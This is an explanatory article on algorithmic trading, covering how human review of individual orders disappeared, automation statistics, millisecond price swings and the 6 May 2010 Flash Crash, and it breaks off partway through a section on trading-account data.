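# Algorithmic trading and the human role when no one sees individual decisions

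## How trading decisions passed from people to machines

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide the price and size of orders in financial markets, and when and where to send them. In most large electronic markets, programs now make these decisions faster than anyone could look at them. For most of the twentieth century, a broker or dealer handled each order personally, so someone saw each decision before it took effect and could stop it. This check, called per-decision review, disappeared over about thirty years, mostly without anyone deciding to end it.

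People still choose what to buy and sell, set limits on what the programs may do, halt trading when prices move too sharply, and investigate afterwards. This arrangement has begun to interest people outside finance because AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with limited human direction) can also act too often and too quickly for a person to approve each step.

### One sale, from the manager to the match

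Suppose a portfolio manager at a pension fund decides, perhaps after weeks of work, to sell 500,000 shares of a company whose stock trades at about $40. She gives the whole trade, called the parent order, to the fund's trader. The trader then chooses a broker, one of the broker's programs, a deadline, and the lowest price to accept.

The trader will not offer all 500,000 shares at once, because the market has limited liquidity, which is the amount people can trade quickly without moving the price far. Large orders push prices against whoever places them. Mahoney and Rauterberg (2018) give two reasons in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*. Other traders suspect that a big seller knows something, so they bid less to protect themselves. The professionals who buy from the seller also end up holding more stock than they want, so they lower their prices to sell it. Brokers used to deal with this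 by "working" a large order, trading it in small pieces and judging when to pause.

An execution algorithm now does that job by splitting the parent order into many small child orders and choosing the timing, price and venue of each. One common type aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of the day's trades in the stock divided by the number of shares traded. To stay close to that average, the program sells in proportion to expected trading volume. If 12 percent of a normal day's volume comes in the first half hour, it tries to sell 12 percent of a 500,000-share order, or 60,000 shares, in that time. At 200 shares each, that takes 300 child orders, and the whole sale takes 2,500.

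Another type tries to reduce implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when the manager made her decision and the average price the fund actually got. If the stock stood at $40.00 and the fund averaged $39.94, the shortfall is six cents a share, or $30,000. The program balances the cost of pushing the price down by selling fast against the risk that the price falls while it waits. According to the research firm Greenwich (2021), these two types and "dark only" algorithms, which use only venues that do not display their orders, were the three most popular in 2020. Implementation shortfall algorithms accounted for 20 percent of algorithmic volume.

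Each child order then needs a destination. According to the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets), this can be an exchange, an alternative trading system run by a broker, or an off-exchange market maker. For an institutional algorithm, a routing program usually chooses the destination, and another program checks the order against preset limits before it is sent.

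At the exchange, a program called the matching engine keeps the order book, a list of unexecuted offers to buy and sell. It ranks them by price, then by time of arrival. Suppose the book holds a bid for 100 shares at $39.98, a later bid for 300 at the same price, and a bid for 1,000 at $39.97. A child order then arrives to sell 200 shares at the best available price. The engine gives 100 to the first bidder and 100 to the second, and the bidder at $39.97 gets nothing. The algorithm could instead have placed a limit order, which has a fixed price, to sell at $40.00. That order would have waited behind any earlier offers at that price.

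The buyer is quite likely to be a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference, known as the spread. The market maker also trades through a program, often as part of high-frequency trading, which depends on very fast reactions, many orders and short holding periods. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal definition. The important point for supervision is how far the human decision is from the trade. The fund's 2,500 child orders carry out a manager's decision to sell, whereas the market maker's purchase of 200 shares came from a strategy that someone had approved, and no person chose that particular purchase.

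### From the floor to the matching engine

On the old floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), brokers traded face to face in a continuous auction. A specialist, a dealer whom the exchange assigned to each stock, traded with those who found no other counterparty. Unlisted stocks traded by telephone at prices that dealers quoted. In both systems, people saw every trade because there was no other way to make one, not because anyone had designed the system as a safety check.

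Institutional investors were the first to strain trading on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Their share of its volume rose from 28 percent in 1960 to 52 percent in 1969, and their orders were too large for the auction to absorb easily. Brokers began negotiating blocks of stock off the floor, "upstairs", and bringing the finished deals down for execution. Around 1970, as Mahoney and Rauterberg recount, a falling market and a large backlog of paperwork helped to ruin many smaller brokerage firms.

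Markets first used computers to carry information. Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a network that showed dealers' quotes on screens, though a customer's broker still had to contact the dealer to trade. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to build a "national market system" linking trading venues, and the SEC abolished fixed brokerage commissions. The NYSE began sending small orders electronically to the specialist's post in 1976. From 1978 the Intermarket Trading System let brokers route an order to whichever exchange had the best price. People still executed the orders that these systems delivered.

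Electronic delivery also made it easier to trade a whole basket of stocks at once, which led to the first big public dispute about computers in markets. In program trading, traders bought or sold many stocks as a single transaction, often in combination with stock index futures. Portfolio insurance was a formula that directed a fund to sell more index futures as the market fell. People blamed both for the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost almost 23 percent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that this kind of mechanical selling played a large part in the collapse. Other explanations had little to do with computers. *Proprietary Algorithmic Trading*, a Mercatus Center chapter, lists a larger-than-expected federal budget deficit and proposed tax legislation among the stresses of the preceding days. Prices also collapsed in countries with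 hardly any program trading.

The dispute was never clearly resolved. Floor traders, though, filled many of the portfolio insurers' futures orders by hand. The selling was mechanical because the funds had committed to a rule, and the people handling the orders did not interrupt it. Responses to the crash both limited and expanded automation. The NYSE restricted program traders' use of its electronic routing on volatile days. Investors complained that Nasdaq dealers had stopped answering their telephones during the crash, and in 1988 Nasdaq's market makers had to start accepting small customer orders through an automatic execution system.

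In the 1990s dealers faced direct competition from electronic communication networks, computerised order books run by brokers, where customers' orders could meet without a dealer in between. A scandal over dealers' quotes helped these networks. Researchers found that Nasdaq market makers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, so the typical spread was at least 25 cents when the minimum price step was 12.5 cents. Mahoney and Rauterberg allow that there may have been innocent explanations. The SEC was not persuaded that customers were getting competitive prices, and in 1996 it adopted the Order Handling Rules, which required market makers to publish customers' orders that were better than their own quotes. The episode is a reason not to idealise the manual market, since people were responsible for all of those quotes.

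Two further changes completed the shift to machines in US stock trading. In 2001 markets switched from fractions to decimal prices, which cut the minimum price step from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS. Its order protection rule generally stops a venue from executing an order at a worse price than another venue displays, but it protects only quotes that a computer can reach immediately and automatically, so the rest of the market no longer had to wait while a specialist decided whether to honour a price.

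The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in 2005 to 25 percent in 2009. The exchange still has "designated market makers", successors to the specialists, but brokers overwhelmingly use its electronic system. At brokers and fund managers, algorithms took over much of the work of feeding large orders into the market gradually. Mahoney and Rauterberg think it very likely that neither Congress nor the SEC foresaw how this would turn out. Congress had hoped that investors would trade directly with one another, but high-frequency firms became the middlemen.

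### Why nobody could go on checking each order

None of the rules described here barred a firm from having a person approve every order, but a firm that did so would have lost money because of how the order book works.

Suppose two firms want to buy at $39.98. One sends its bid at once, and the other waits two seconds for a reviewer. The first firm is then ahead in the queue, and the second trades only after sellers have used up every bid in front of it. That tends to happen when many people are selling and the price is about to drop. So the slower firm misses a good share of the profitable trades and gets the unprofitable ones.

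Waiting for human review is worse for a market maker, because its old quotes stay open while the reviewer decides. Suppose it offers shares at $40.00 and news arrives that makes them worth $40.05. Until it cancels the offer, anyone faster can buy at the old price, and the market maker loses five cents a share. It could protect itself by quoting a wider spread, but then routing programs would send their orders to a competitor with a better price.

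Having a person review each trade also became too expensive. At the 25-cent spreads of the old Nasdaq, a market maker that bought and resold 100 shares could make $25, enough to pay for a person's attention. At a one-cent spread, the same trade makes a dollar at most, which pays a $60-an-hour reviewer for one minute. Decimal pricing brought this change at about the time that machines became too fast for people to review their trades.

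The pension fund is under less time pressure, since a sale that lasts all day does not depend on being first to every trade. Even so, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of its 2,500 child orders would need almost seven hours, which is longer than the six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. Many of the prices would have changed before the reviewer approved the orders. The trader can still usefully supervise the program by watching a running total and stopping the algorithm if something looks wrong, but no longer reviews each decision.

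An exchange can in principle impose the same delay on all its users, so that no firm loses by waiting. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A delay long enough for a person to read each order would be thousands of times longer, and traders would have a strong reason to move to a venue without one. Only a rule binding all firms and exchanges could have preserved human review, and US regulators were pushing for faster trading.

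### How much of trading is automated

Official figures separate automated from manual trading in US futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. They come from *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a paper by two economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Haynes and Roberts used transaction records from the exchange group CME. The figures are shares of traded volume, so they exclude orders that never led to a trade. "Non-electronic" covers the old trading pits and large deals that two parties negotiate privately.

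| Product group | Automated, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 (%) | Automated, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 (%) | Manual, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 (%) | Non-electronic, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7 | 84.4 | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Equities | 71.6 | 73.7 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| Interest rates | 66.8 | 71.2 | 25.3 | 3.5 |
| Metals | 54.1 | 67.6 | 29.4 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 66.5 | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| Agriculture | 48.5 | 55.5 | 41.3 | 3.2 |

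Weighting each group by its share of the whole market puts automated trading at about 70 percent of volume in the later period, up from 65 percent in the earlier one. In the later period, about 26 percent of volume was manual, more than the usual talk of robot markets suggests, and under 4 percent was non-electronic.

In futures on the S&P 500 stock index, programs accounted for 77 percent of the volume in plain purchases and sales but only 32 percent in spread trades, which combine two or more contracts. Manual activity also rose whenever contracts neared expiry and holders had to move their positions to a later date. In many products, large automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while manual traders held theirs far longer. Futures on the Nasdaq 100 index went against the general shift to automation, becoming more manual between the two periods even as their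 volume grew from 134 to 176 million contracts.

Another CFTC staff study found higher automated shares. According to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, livestock was the only one of eight CME markets where less than 70 percent of trades were automated. Haynes and Roberts put grains and oilseeds at 55 percent. The two studies may be counting different things. If automated trades are smaller on average, they make up a larger share of trades than of contracts. The Haynes and Roberts data end in October 2018, and given the trend up to then, the automated share is probably higher today.

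Orders far outnumber trades. US regulators collect records of stock and options orders in a database called the consolidated audit trail. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The database's 2016 plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion a year. In a separate order approving cuts to the database's costs, the SEC (2026) blamed the overrun largely on growth in trading activity.

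An event is any recorded step in handling an order, such as its receipt, routing, modification, cancellation or execution, so a single order produces several. Still, the 2024 total averages roughly 610 billion events per trading day. About 26 million people would have to work the whole session to look at each event for one second.

The gap between quoting and trading is clearest in options. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Options transactions averaged 8.4 million a day in 2025, according to figures from the industry regulator FINRA, reported by Mondo Visione. That is about 29,000 quotes for every trade. Quote counts do not measure automation directly, and they also grow when exchanges list more contracts. But at around ten million quotes a second, machines are almost certainly sending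 them.

### What happened to market quality

Economists judge a market's quality by factors such as the spread, the quantity available near the best price, and how quickly prices reflect news. A common measure is the effective spread, which is twice the difference between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best bid and offer at that moment. If the best bid is $39.98 and the best offer is $40.00, someone who sells at $39.98 pays an effective spread of two cents.

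Automated trading has a good record on ordinary days. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), which Congress requested in 2018, concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types of it may make periods of stress worse. These are the staff's conclusions, and the Commission took no view. Mahoney and Rauterberg likewise find that small investors trade faster and more cheaply than ever before. An SEC speech, *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*, also compared automated markets favorably with the old manual ones, though the speaker doubted that investors had received the full benefit of the new technology.

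Decimal prices, the end of fixed commissions and competition between venues also lowered trading costs over the same decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of algorithms. Narrow average spreads on normal days also don't show whether firms will keep supplying liquidity when conditions turn dangerous, which matters most to a supervisor. The specialist had an obligation to keep quoting prices, but many of the firms that replaced him supply liquidity only as a by-product of seeking profit and may withdraw in those conditions.

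Later official evidence on market stress is limited, and the case for concern rests mainly on individual incidents. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites a CFTC study's warning that high-speed trading with humans "out of the loop" has at times disrupted markets. The example given is the faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, so the warning is an old one, repeated without new measurements.

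Specialists in market structure had seen one danger early. Angel, Harris and Spatt (2011), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, warned that thinly capitalised brokers were letting electronic traders into the market under the brokers' names without adequate real-time controls, and they backed an SEC proposal to deal with it. Knight Capital had commissioned the paper. The controls that have taken over from per-decision review are:

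- pre-trade controls
- kill switches
- circuit breakers and price bands
- the cancellation of clearly mistaken trades
- post-trade surveillance

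## Price swings shorter than a human reaction

Some price swings begin and end before a person could notice them. On 4 November 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14 percent in 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden swings in US stock prices between January 2006 and February 2011, including this one. The crash of May 2010 lasted for minutes, so people had some time to respond during it, but they could respond to the Ambac fall only after it was over. Researchers disagree about what causes these very short swings and know even less about how much harm they do.

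### Finding a crash that lasts milliseconds

Johnson's group, mostly physicists at the University of Miami, included Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the market data firm that had first drawn attention to these events. To count as a crash, a stock's price had to tick down at least ten times before ticking up, and fall by more than 0.8 percent, in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike had to meet the same criteria in the upward direction. Crashes and spikes together averaged about 14 per trading day across all the stocks in the data.

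Percentages can make the events look more dramatic than they were. Ambac fell 22 cents from an implied starting price of about $1.57, so a one-cent step moved the stock by more than half a percent.

The researchers then asked whether very short events differ from longer ones. They fitted a power law to the sizes of all events lasting at least a certain time, then repeated this with shorter and shorter minimum times. Under a power law, doubling the size of a move always divides its frequency by the same factor, and price moves over longer periods roughly follow this pattern. The fit was very good for events of a second or more, but it broke down as shorter events were included. Johnson and colleagues put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

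### Where the human limit comes from

Johnson and colleagues write that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond. They cite a 1995 book on chess players' thinking by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma and a 2009 report on reaction times in control systems. None of the human reaction times in the paper come from traders.

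The chess figure probably comes from an experiment that Saariluoma published in 1984, which Smith, Gobet and Lane (2009) describe in *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks*. Eight players looked at boards with only a white king and one black piece, and decided whether the king was in check. The one grandmaster took about a third as long as the beginners. If this is the source, the 650 milliseconds is one person's time for recognising a check, and it probably includes pressing a button. Checkmate would take longer to recognise, since response times grow with the complexity of a chess task, according to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*.

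Noticing something is much quicker than understanding it. A university-age student takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal. Smith and colleagues built a computer model of the chess task that allowed 200 milliseconds for the initial reaction and the button press together, then added time for finding the two pieces on the board and working out whether one attacked the other. The simulated players with the least chess knowledge took 1,320 milliseconds in all. Those with the most took 606, and spent about two thirds of that time finding the pieces and working out the attack.

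A trader who sees a price collapse has to work out whether the cause is news, a mistake or a large seller, and then whether to cancel orders, buy or do nothing. The chess figures leave out the time this decision takes, and they assume that the person is already looking in the right place. MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment on drivers who had only just looked back at the road, as someone supervising a semiautonomous car might have to do. Earlier studies had tested people who were watching for hazards the whole time. A trader responsible for several hundred stocks is more like the driver who had looked away. One second is therefore an optimistic estimate of how quickly a trader could intervene, and most of the events would be over by then.

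### Do machines set these prices alone?

Johnson and colleagues interpret the break in their data as a change in who sets prices. Over periods longer than about a second, people and machines both influence prices, and over shorter periods the market becomes "all-machine". The paper supports this interpretation with a model in which *N* traders compete, each holding a few simple strategies and using whichever has done best lately. The strategies respond to the last *m* price moves, recorded only as ups and downs, and there are 2ᵐ⁺¹ distinct strategies.

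Suppose there are 100 traders with two strategies each. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 possible strategies, so traders rarely share one and their orders tend to offset each other. The model's formula gives a typical price move (a standard deviation) of about 9.5 units. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so many traders buy or sell together, and the typical move is at least 14 units. The gap widens with more traders. With 400, the typical move is about 16 units when *m* is 9 and at least 58 when *m* is 3. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs have to be simple and can't consult much history, so trading on timescales under one second resembles the case with few strategies.

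The model produces frequent abrupt moves, but so would many other models. The price records don't show who was trading, and according to the paper, choosing between explanations may require traders' identities and details of how each exchange works. Spikes were about as common as crashes, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that a faulty rule about crashes was responsible, such as the uptick rule, which restricts short selling when a price is falling. That is reasonable, but a rule that affects buying and selling alike could still be the cause.

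### Sweeping one exchange

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed a rule of that kind in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. The 5,140 events they studied came from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, and made up just over a quarter of the total for 2006 to 2011.

The order protection rule in Regulation NMS covered only the best quote on each exchange, not the bids and offers behind it. A trader could use an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange executes at once without checking prices elsewhere, but had to send simultaneous orders large enough to take the best quotes on the other exchanges.

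Suppose exchange A has bids for 300 shares at $40.00 and at each four-cent step below that. Exchange B has a bid for 300 at $40.00 and another for 5,000 at $39.99. A trader sells 300 shares on B and sweeps A with an order to sell 3,300. The sweep trades at eleven prices, from $40.00 down to $39.60. The ten downward ticks and 1 percent fall are enough to count as a crash. The bid for 5,000 shares at $39.99 remains unfilled on B because the rule did not protect it.

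Something like this seems to have happened to Goldman Sachs on 7 October 2008. Its shares fell $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades totalling 86,000 shares, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues attribute 67.9 percent of their events to sweeps and another 4.6 percent to exchanges' own routing systems, which could send part of an ordinary order to a venue with a better price and then execute the rest on their own book. The remaining 27.5 percent fitted neither description.

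Johnson has since suggested another possible cause of some of these swings. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) shows half a second of trading in the oil company Suncor, during which delayed price reports arrived in bunches a few milliseconds before the price lurched. Programs that relied on the slower reports may have mistaken each bunch for a burst of new activity. This is a single example, and the timing alone can't prove the cause.

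Golub and colleagues have better evidence about the mechanism than the 2012 model offers, because the trade records contain the sweep markers. But the markers don't show that a single trader caused each burst, and several programs may have swept the same book together. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders because of the speed, but they call this speculation. Three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, a person could just as well have decided to sell a lot of Goldman Sachs stock quickly and left the execution to a broker's program.

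In that case, someone could have prevented the crash before the order went out, because sweep orders carry a limit price. With a limit of $39.90, the sweep would have stopped after 900 shares and a fall of eight cents. Once it had started, watching a screen would have helped little. In an estimated 38 percent of the events, traders had cancelled the best displayed quotes before the public data feed could show that they were gone.

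There is less evidence of harm. The average spread across all exchanges rose from 0.24 percent of the price in the minute before an event to 0.58 percent in the minute after, so people who traded just afterwards probably paid more. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the event widened the spread or the same rush of trading caused both. If the Goldman Sachs shares sold evenly as the price fell, the sellers got roughly $80,000 less than they would have at the starting price, and the buyers gained the same amount. The study doesn't track those gains and losses.

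### Thin order books and slow recoveries

A sweep only moves the price this far if there are few orders in its way. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined this in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, using almost the same definition of an event and 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 events. Of these, 444 were in American Airlines, at the time of a short squeeze (when traders who had bet on a price fall rush to buy shares back).

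For each event, the researchers compared the biggest jump in the quotes with the number of shares traded before the price had moved 0.8 percent. Bigger jumps tended to go with smaller volumes, which suggests that a shortage of waiting orders mattered more than heavy buying or selling. Spreads were also widening, on average, before the events began. Most events came shortly after the main session opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when order books are filling up or emptying.

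Henrichs and colleagues think these events happen when traders cancel limit orders, leaving gaps in the order book, and the next order to trade immediately makes the price jump across a gap. Their group had earlier found that single "large" orders set off 60 percent of the events in 2007 and 2008, where "large" means that the order moved the quotes a long way, not necessarily that it was for many shares. If they are right, either a person or a program could have cancelled the old orders or sent the new one, so very short events don't imply an all-machine market. However, they didn't have the full order book, and they don't rule out other causes.

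The widening spread could in principle serve as a warning. But the study counts the quote changes before a swing rather than the seconds, so it doesn't show whether a person would have time to act.

Recovery is slower than the Goldman Sachs case suggests. Henrichs and colleagues measured how much of each move the price later reversed. If a stock falls from $40.00 to $39.60 and then climbs to $39.90, it has recovered 75 percent. A few stocks recovered after a single trade, but most stayed near their new price at first. Within 50 to 100 trades it was generally clear whether the recovery would be almost complete or only partial. People may therefore have time to deal with the effects of an event they missed. They would still have to judge whether the new price was a mistake, because a price that stays down may have done someone lasting damage or may be more accurate than the old one.

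### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Programs also act faster than people can when prices are calm. When news makes a quote out of date, the market maker races to cancel it before faster traders can use it. Ordinary exchange data record only the successful attempts, so researchers could not see these races directly. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the legal powers of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the stocks in the FTSE 350 index. These messages include the exchange's replies to orders and cancellations that came too late. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages.

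They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The first two messages also had to arrive too close together for the later sender to have been reacting to the earlier one. The maximum gap depended on how long the exchange took to process the first message, but never exceeded 500 microseconds (millionths of a second).

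The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The median time between the first successful message and the first failed one was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was between 5 and 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the first failed message had reached the exchange before the winning one but lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. All the races in a typical FTSE 100 stock took up 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

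The fastest response to an update from the exchange took 29 microseconds, while a simple human reaction takes 200 milliseconds, almost 7,000 times as long. This is much firmer evidence that nobody can intervene than the price studies provide, because Aquilina and colleagues could see the competing messages themselves. But their data cover one exchange over nine weeks, and a race between these messages is usually nothing like a crash. The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, and about a fifth of races would have lost money if valued a second later.

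Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent, because market makers recover their losses on outdated quotes through wider spreads. Extrapolating from UK data, they put the total at stake in stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They propose changing how the exchange matches orders, for example with frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short interval and then matches them together. Arriving ten microseconds earlier would then seldom matter, and nobody would need to look at individual orders to make the system work.

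## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US stock indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then regained most of that second loss almost as quickly. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny.

The main account is a report SEC and CFTC staff published that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of its summary. The staff describe two crises, the first in stock index futures and the second in individual stocks.

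### The afternoon by the clock

The first crisis was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on CME's electronic system. Traders were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the bids in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff report doesn't name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

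| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The company starts an execution algorithm. High-frequency traders are probably among the first buyers, and they build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent. |
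| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses trading in the E-mini. Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes its sale. |
| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back near their earlier prices, after some have traded at absurd ones. |

The fall spread to stocks through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when the same thing has different prices in different places. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the index and whose shares trade like a stock (an exchange-traded fund). SPY fell more than 6 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

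### How the algorithm sped itself up

The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no schedule for spreading the sale over the day. Heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, so a rule like this can work well in a calm market. But if ten traders pass one contract along within a minute, volume rises by ten, even if none of them wants to keep it.

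Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm starts by selling 900. If long-term investors buy all 900 and keep them, total volume is 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute. If fast traders buy the 900 instead, and each contract changes hands ten times within the minute, counting the first sale, those contracts add 9,000 to volume.

| Minute | Algorithm's sales if each contract trades once | Algorithm's sales if each trades ten times | Total volume if each trades ten times |
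|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

By the fifth minute, the algorithm is selling four times as fast as it did at the start, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. If each contract it sells trades *r* times, volume in any minute is 10,000 plus 0.09*r* times the previous minute's volume. With *r* at 10, volume would level off at 100,000 a minute. With *r* above about 11, it would keep growing until the algorithm had sold everything.

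Real trading was far less regular, but the staff report describes the same loop. The algorithm responded to the rise in volume by sending orders faster, arguably before long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had absorbed the earlier ones. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes.

### Five seconds without a trade

Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few bids, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or a little over half a percent at that day's prices, CME's stop logic pauses trading before they execute. It had done so several times in the autumn of 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

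According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order can execute. After five seconds, the exchange restarts trading with an auction like the one that opens each day.

Selling pressure eased during those five seconds and more buyers came in, perhaps partly because bidding had become safer. In a falling market, a new bid often trades at once with someone who is selling just ahead of the next drop. During the pause, a buyer could place a bid, see whether others were bidding too, and withdraw it if they were not. Someone already watching the screen might have done this in five seconds, but nobody could have found out in that time why the price was falling. Programs probably placed many of the new bids.

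The E-mini reached its low just before the pause, which is fairly good evidence that the pause helped, though not proof, because a price 5 percent lower might soon have attracted buyers anyway. But stocks kept trading during the pause, so for five seconds arbitrageurs could not keep stock and futures prices in line, as Lee, Cheng and Koh point out in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*.

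### When every firm stops to think

Many firms that supplied liquidity in stocks had programmed their trading systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before restarting them. At about 2:45 p.m., the fall that had begun in futures triggered these pauses at many firms.

The people in charge then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told SEC and CFTC staff that they had asked whether the prices were real or a data error, how much more risk they could take, and whether their computers could handle the volume. So many kinds of securities had fallen together that some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

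They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and let others stand. Suppose a stock trades at $40 at 2:40 p.m., and during the crash a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 and resells them at $25, for an apparent profit of $10,000. That evening the exchanges cancel every trade at a price 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price, as they did on 6 May. The firm's purchase, at 62.5 percent below $40, is cancelled, but its sale, at 37.5 percent below, stands. The firm has to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 to deliver what it sold at $25, so it loses about $15,000. During the crash, firms didn't know what cutoff the exchanges would choose.

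Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and their traders could keep up with only some of the securities that their programs had covered.

Each firm had good reasons to pause. Suppose ten firms each bid for 1,000 shares of a stock, and investors want to sell 4,000. If one firm pauses, the other nine can still buy all 4,000. If seven pause, the remaining three can buy only 3,000, and they hold them all in a falling market. So every firm that pauses gives the others a stronger reason to follow. The firms' systems used different combinations of signals, but the fall was steep enough to stop many of them at about the same time.

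Meanwhile, more sell orders reached the exchanges. Wholesale firms that normally bought directly from small investors began sending those investors' orders to the exchanges instead, and falling prices triggered small investors' stop orders. In some stocks the only bids left were stub quotes, some as low as one cent. Market makers, who had to show both a bid and an offer at all times, posted these quotes at prices where they never expected to trade. Shares of the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after trading in the E-mini had resumed.

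Short sales (sales of borrowed shares) made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. Selling short at a penny can earn at most a penny a share, so Lee and colleagues infer that programs placed at least some of these orders. Their inference is probably right, and a person checking each order would be unlikely to have approved such orders.

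Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices, but more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at extreme prices. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. The SEC told Congress five days later that more than a quarter of them had temporarily lost over half their 2 p.m. value.

The exchanges' safeguards were also uncoordinated. When a stock moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, while other exchanges did not. Some observers told the regulators that this sent sell orders to places with even fewer buyers. Others thought the slower trading had given buyers time to arrive. Lee and colleagues, who reconstructed the crash in a simulated market, favour the first view and suspect that halts at different times in different markets made the crash worse. In their earlier simulations, prices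 became erratic once somewhere between 60 and 80 percent of traders were following trends by similar rules. They found no direct link to high-frequency trading itself. This is only a model, but like the firms' pauses, it suggests that the market was vulnerable because many systems responded to a falling price in the same way.

### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues had data identifying the buyer's and seller's accounts for every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May. The data covered over 15,000 accounts.

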